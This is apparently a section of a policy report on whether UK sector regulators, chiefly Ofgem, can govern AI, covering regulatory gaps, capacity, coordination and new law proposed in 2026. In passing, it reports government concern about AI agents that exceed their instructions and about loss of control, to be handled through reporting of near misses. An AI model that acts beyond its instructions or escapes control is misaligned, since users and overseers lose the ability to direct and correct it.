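| Main stated aim | Showing the public how regulators apply the five principles | Growth through safe use of AI |
| Contents | Legal powers, steps on the five principles, risks, skills, staff and budgets | Guidance, approvals that suit products updated after approval, access to anonymised or synthetic data, sandboxes |
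| Deadline | 30 April 2024 | May 2026 |
| Later reporting | Plans for the next 12 months | Annual reports on innovation and growth |

In the template letter, Kendall and Kyle asked regulators to report annually on how regulation has "enabled innovation and growth", with metrics, lessons and any changes needed to remove barriers. They wrote that adoption depends on people's confidence that AI is safe, but they did not mention the five principles or request figures on staff and budgets. They also did not request an analysis of risks, so a regulator could answer in full without reporting any cases of harm.

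Ministers also sought closer involvement in the regulators' work. Donelan had let Ofcom decide the form and substance of its answer in 2024, but in 2026 Kendall and Kyle asked each regulator to work closely with DSIT and its own sponsoring department on the plan. However, annual reports would fix a weakness of the 2024 request, which produced one set of documents and no regular follow-up.

Ofgem's work already matches much of the new request. It published its revised guidance on 13 May 2026, and its sandbox covers testing and synthetic data. The item on approvals matters less to Ofgem, which licenses companies, than to a regulator that approves individual products. But no plan from Ofgem in answer to the letter appears in a web search or in Ofgem's list of its AI work. Ofgem may have published one under another title, or treated the guidance and the sandbox as its answer.

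### Other regulators since 2024

Other regulators from the 2024 list have kept publishing. Ofcom produced an AI strategy for 2025/26 before the government left Ofcom off the new list. The Bank of England set out its position in a letter in April 2026, the ICO published a plan in May, the month of the new deadline, and an FCA review followed in July. Like Ofgem's papers, these are evidence of activity, but they don't show whether customers of banks or platforms are safer.

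In October and November 2026 the DRCF issued a statement and a letter on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Ofgem expected in 2024 that such agents would reach the energy market, but it is still not a member of the DRCF.

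## Criticisms of leaving AI to existing regulators, and the replies

The best argument for the sector-led model is that the harm AI can do depends on where people use it, and existing regulators know those settings. Ofgem knows how power cuts happen and how suppliers treat customers in debt, both of which a new AI agency would have to learn. A sector regulator can also revise its guidance within a year, as Ofgem did, while a new law usually takes longer. And companies avoid a second set of rules for conduct their licences already cover, which is largely why Energy UK opposed new requirements for AI.

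Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example also supports the critics' case, though, since inspectors need a law to enforce.

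There is a little evidence on how regulation affects access to new AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, which has a general AI law. The difference between the UK and the EU fits the view that heavier rules slow access, but it is small and could have other causes.

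Much of the recent criticism comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers. It opened an inquiry in July 2025 and heard from outside experts, regulators, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, covers problems before, during and after the use of an AI system, including a lack of transparency, uncertain legal liability and the lack of an effective remedy. An inquiry of this kind is good at finding weak points in the law, but it cannot measure how often they lead to harm.

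Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, conceded part of the defenders' case in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He said that regulation should be proportionate and target the greatest risks. He also said that no country yet had an approach "fit for purpose", which leaves the critics without a proven alternative to point to.

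### Principles without legal force

DSIT planned the statutory duty to give the five principles some legal backing, but it never became law. The Conservative government that proposed it lost power in July 2024, five months after the consultation response. Labour instead planned a bill on the most advanced AI models. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary inquiry that the consultation on this bill had reportedly slipped to 2026, and that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would put duties on a few developers and none on Ofgem. A published decision on the statutory duty is hard to find, and by the time of the 2026 request ministers had stopped mentioning the principles.

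Defenders can reply that the principles never needed legal force of their own, because binding law, such as the licence rules on fair treatment, already supports them. This reply is good for fairness but poor for explainability, for which Ofgem found no basis in energy law. Even for explainability, the duty might have changed little, since Ofgem could still have decided that it needed no new rule.

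Critics now want much more than the duty. The committee called for an AI bill covering the whole supply chain and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers and a ban on using AI to infer emotions. The government had two months to reply.

On redress, Sobel said that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. This seems the stronger part of the committee's case. A household can already complain about its energy supplier, but it may not suspect that an algorithm treated it differently from its neighbours. Ofgem's 2026 guidance encourages companies to tell people where they use AI, but does not require it.

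### Gaps and overlaps between remits

Some parts of the economy have no regulator of their own. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, assessed the white paper's plans on their coverage, on regulators' capability and on urgency. It drew on a legal analysis it had commissioned of how existing law would protect people in hypothetical cases. It found that regulators covered large areas, such as recruitment and employment, only partly or not at all.

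Energy does have a regulator, so its regulatory gap is different. In a hypothetical case, an energy supplier buys an AI system that decides which customers in debt to call first, which to offer a payment plan and which should move to a prepayment meter. A software company built the system on another developer's large model. The system learns from past records that some customers pay quickly under pressure, so it presses them harder, including some who are disabled and some who pay by leaving the heating off.

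Four regulators could act, each on part of the problem.

| Regulator | What it could do about the supplier | Its hold over the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | Investigate a breach of licence rules on fair treatment, debt or prepayment meters, fine the supplier and order compensation | No licence conditions to enforce, because the developer does not need a licence |
| ICO | Check that the supplier uses personal data lawfully and lets customers contest significant automated decisions | Data protection law, but only where the developer itself handles personal data |
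| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Investigate whether the system puts disabled people or another protected group at an unjustified disadvantage | Equality law, if the developer itself breaks it |
| CMA | Enforce consumer law against misleading or aggressive debt collection | Competition law, and consumer law where the developer deals with consumers |

None of the four regulators has a general power to make the developer test its model for unfair debt decisions before selling it. The customer may not know which one to approach, and each regulator could reasonably expect another to take the lead. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in equality law, so a system that was merely harsh on poor households would be mainly a matter for Ofgem.

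The harm in this example is realistic, with or without AI. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The Ofgem Review* (2026) describes how suppliers broke the rules on forcing customers to have prepayment meters. Ofgem required them to provide £18.6 million in compensation and debt write-offs to 40,000 customers, an average of £465 each, and tightened the rules in 2023. Ofgem can therefore get money back for customers and change the rules, but it did both after the harm, and AI could spread a similar mistake faster. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that expert witnesses told the human rights committee the UK's approach would fail to deal with harms that scale up easily.

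Defenders of the approach, and Ofgem itself, reply that a supplier is responsible for everything it does to its customers, whoever wrote the software. A supplier that risks a large fine has good reason to ask its software vendor for evidence of testing. The government also plans to strengthen Ofgem's powers over suppliers. Under the government's Ofgem Review, which began in December 2024, the regulator would be able to enforce consumer law without going to court, hold executives individually accountable for wrongdoing and limit bonuses when a company breaks the rules. Individual accountability would bring energy regulation closer to the senior managers regime in finance.

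This works as long as the supplier can bargain. A small supplier has little influence over one of the world's largest AI companies, and may not be able to find out how the model was trained. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the companies that develop and deploy AI agents must be responsible for the harm the agents do, because only those companies "could have changed the outcome". Birtwistle was discussing cyberattacks by AI agents, but his argument also applies to debt collection, and it supports the committee's proposal for duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their systems.

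Finance shows that the power to regulate outside suppliers is not enough by itself. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company as a critical third party. It also criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers to serious harm. The Bank and the FCA have stronger accountability rules and larger data teams than Ofgem appears to have.

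### Uneven capacity

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools, which would have been about £770,000 each if split equally among the 13 regulators it asked for strategies. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024). It compared the money with the UK revenues of leading AI developers and asked the next government to provide more, in amounts agreed with the regulators. A public account of how DSIT spent the £10 million is hard to find, so it is unclear whether Ofgem benefited.

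Two years later regulators were still short of money. On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission about their resources, expertise and powers. The witnesses were two directors and the commission's chair (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the regulators warned that legal powers alone could not deal with the harms of AI. Regulators have an interest in asking for larger budgets, which is a reason to discount their evidence somewhat. But their evidence also counts against the simplest case for a new law, because a regulator without enough staff cannot make much use of new powers.

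Ofgem was not among these witnesses, but the Ofgem Review reached a similar finding about it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero consulted suppliers, consumer groups and other firms. Some firms described high staff turnover and gaps in digital and financial expertise. Consumer groups complained of weak enforcement and limited redress, while suppliers complained of overlapping duties. The department concluded that Ofgem's structure, tools and capabilities were no longer sufficient for a more complex energy system.

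Ofgem's staff more than doubled from 890 full-time equivalents in 2014/15 to 2,110 in 2024/25, so its overall size is probably not the problem. Its duties also grew over that period, and the review lists its "ever-increasing remit" among the challenges. These findings concern Ofgem's work as a whole, not its AI team specifically. But they cast some doubt on Ofgem's view that existing energy regulation is suited to AI, because that view depends on the regulator being able to notice when a company breaks the rules.

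One reply is that a single AI regulator would face the same shortage, because it would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, perhaps taking some from Ofcom and the ICO. It would also need people who understood energy, banking and medicine. A shared pool of experts, which the white paper suggested, might help a regulator like Ofgem more, at lower cost.

The government already has one large group of specialists, the technical staff of the AI Security Institute. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026), put their number at more than 100. They test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and in October were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ofgem could learn from these tests about dangers in a model that many energy companies rely on, but not whether a particular supplier's debt system was fair.

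### Weak coordination

DSIT planned the central function to coordinate the separate regulators. But it is hard to find published results from the steering committee, the consultation on the risk register or the review of regulators' powers that it promised in February 2024. Officials may have done some of this work in private, and the change of government that July would have disrupted most plans. But a risk register is of limited use to regulators and companies that cannot see it, and the public cannot tell whether anyone checked for gaps like the one in the debt example.

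As a result, coordination depends mostly on regulators' own arrangements, and Ofgem is not a member of their standing forum, the DRCF. At the February 2026 hearing, the call for closer cooperation came alongside the call for more money. The human rights committee's report describes the regulatory landscape as "fragmented".

The Ofgem Review gives some support to DSIT's old objection that a single AI regulator would cause confusion. Many of those consulted already saw confusion and duplication between Ofgem, its sponsoring department and the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system. An AI regulator with its own powers over energy companies would add a fourth body. One that regulated only developers, and left the use of AI in energy to Ofgem, would overlap less and would fill the gap that Ofgem cannot. Sobel wants the single regulator to set policy, monitor performance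 and enforce the rules, which suggests something closer to the first version.

### The government's position in late 2026

In 2026 the government abolished DSIT, the department that was supposed to monitor the sector-led model. Narayan joined DSIT as a junior minister in September 2025. He is now a minister of state at the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet under Andy Burnham, the new prime minister. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports directly to Burnham and leads the government's wider work on AI.

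This gives AI more weight at the centre of government than it had in 2024, but for a different purpose. In the October statement, Narayan focused on cyberattacks, AI agents that exceed their instructions, and how the government would respond to a serious incident. The old central function was meant to check how regulators such as Ofgem dealt with everyday uses of AI.

Narayan has not ruled out new law. He wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). According to Breese, he said at the Labour Party conference later that month that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright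 law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

The nearest thing to an AI law is a set of powers the government proposed to add to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, including energy. Narayan said on 12 October that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through the reporting of near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment a week later, and that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

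According to Smith, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the bill could cover its developer as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the amendment partly because the government introduced it so late that Parliament had about one day to examine it, and partly because Britain depends on foreign models that their developers might withhold.

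If Smith is right about how far the clause reaches, it would give the state power over developers that Ofgem's licences do not provide. But it would not help the customers in the debt example, because their supplier's system can treat them unfairly while working exactly as its owner intended, with no cyberattack and no loss of control.
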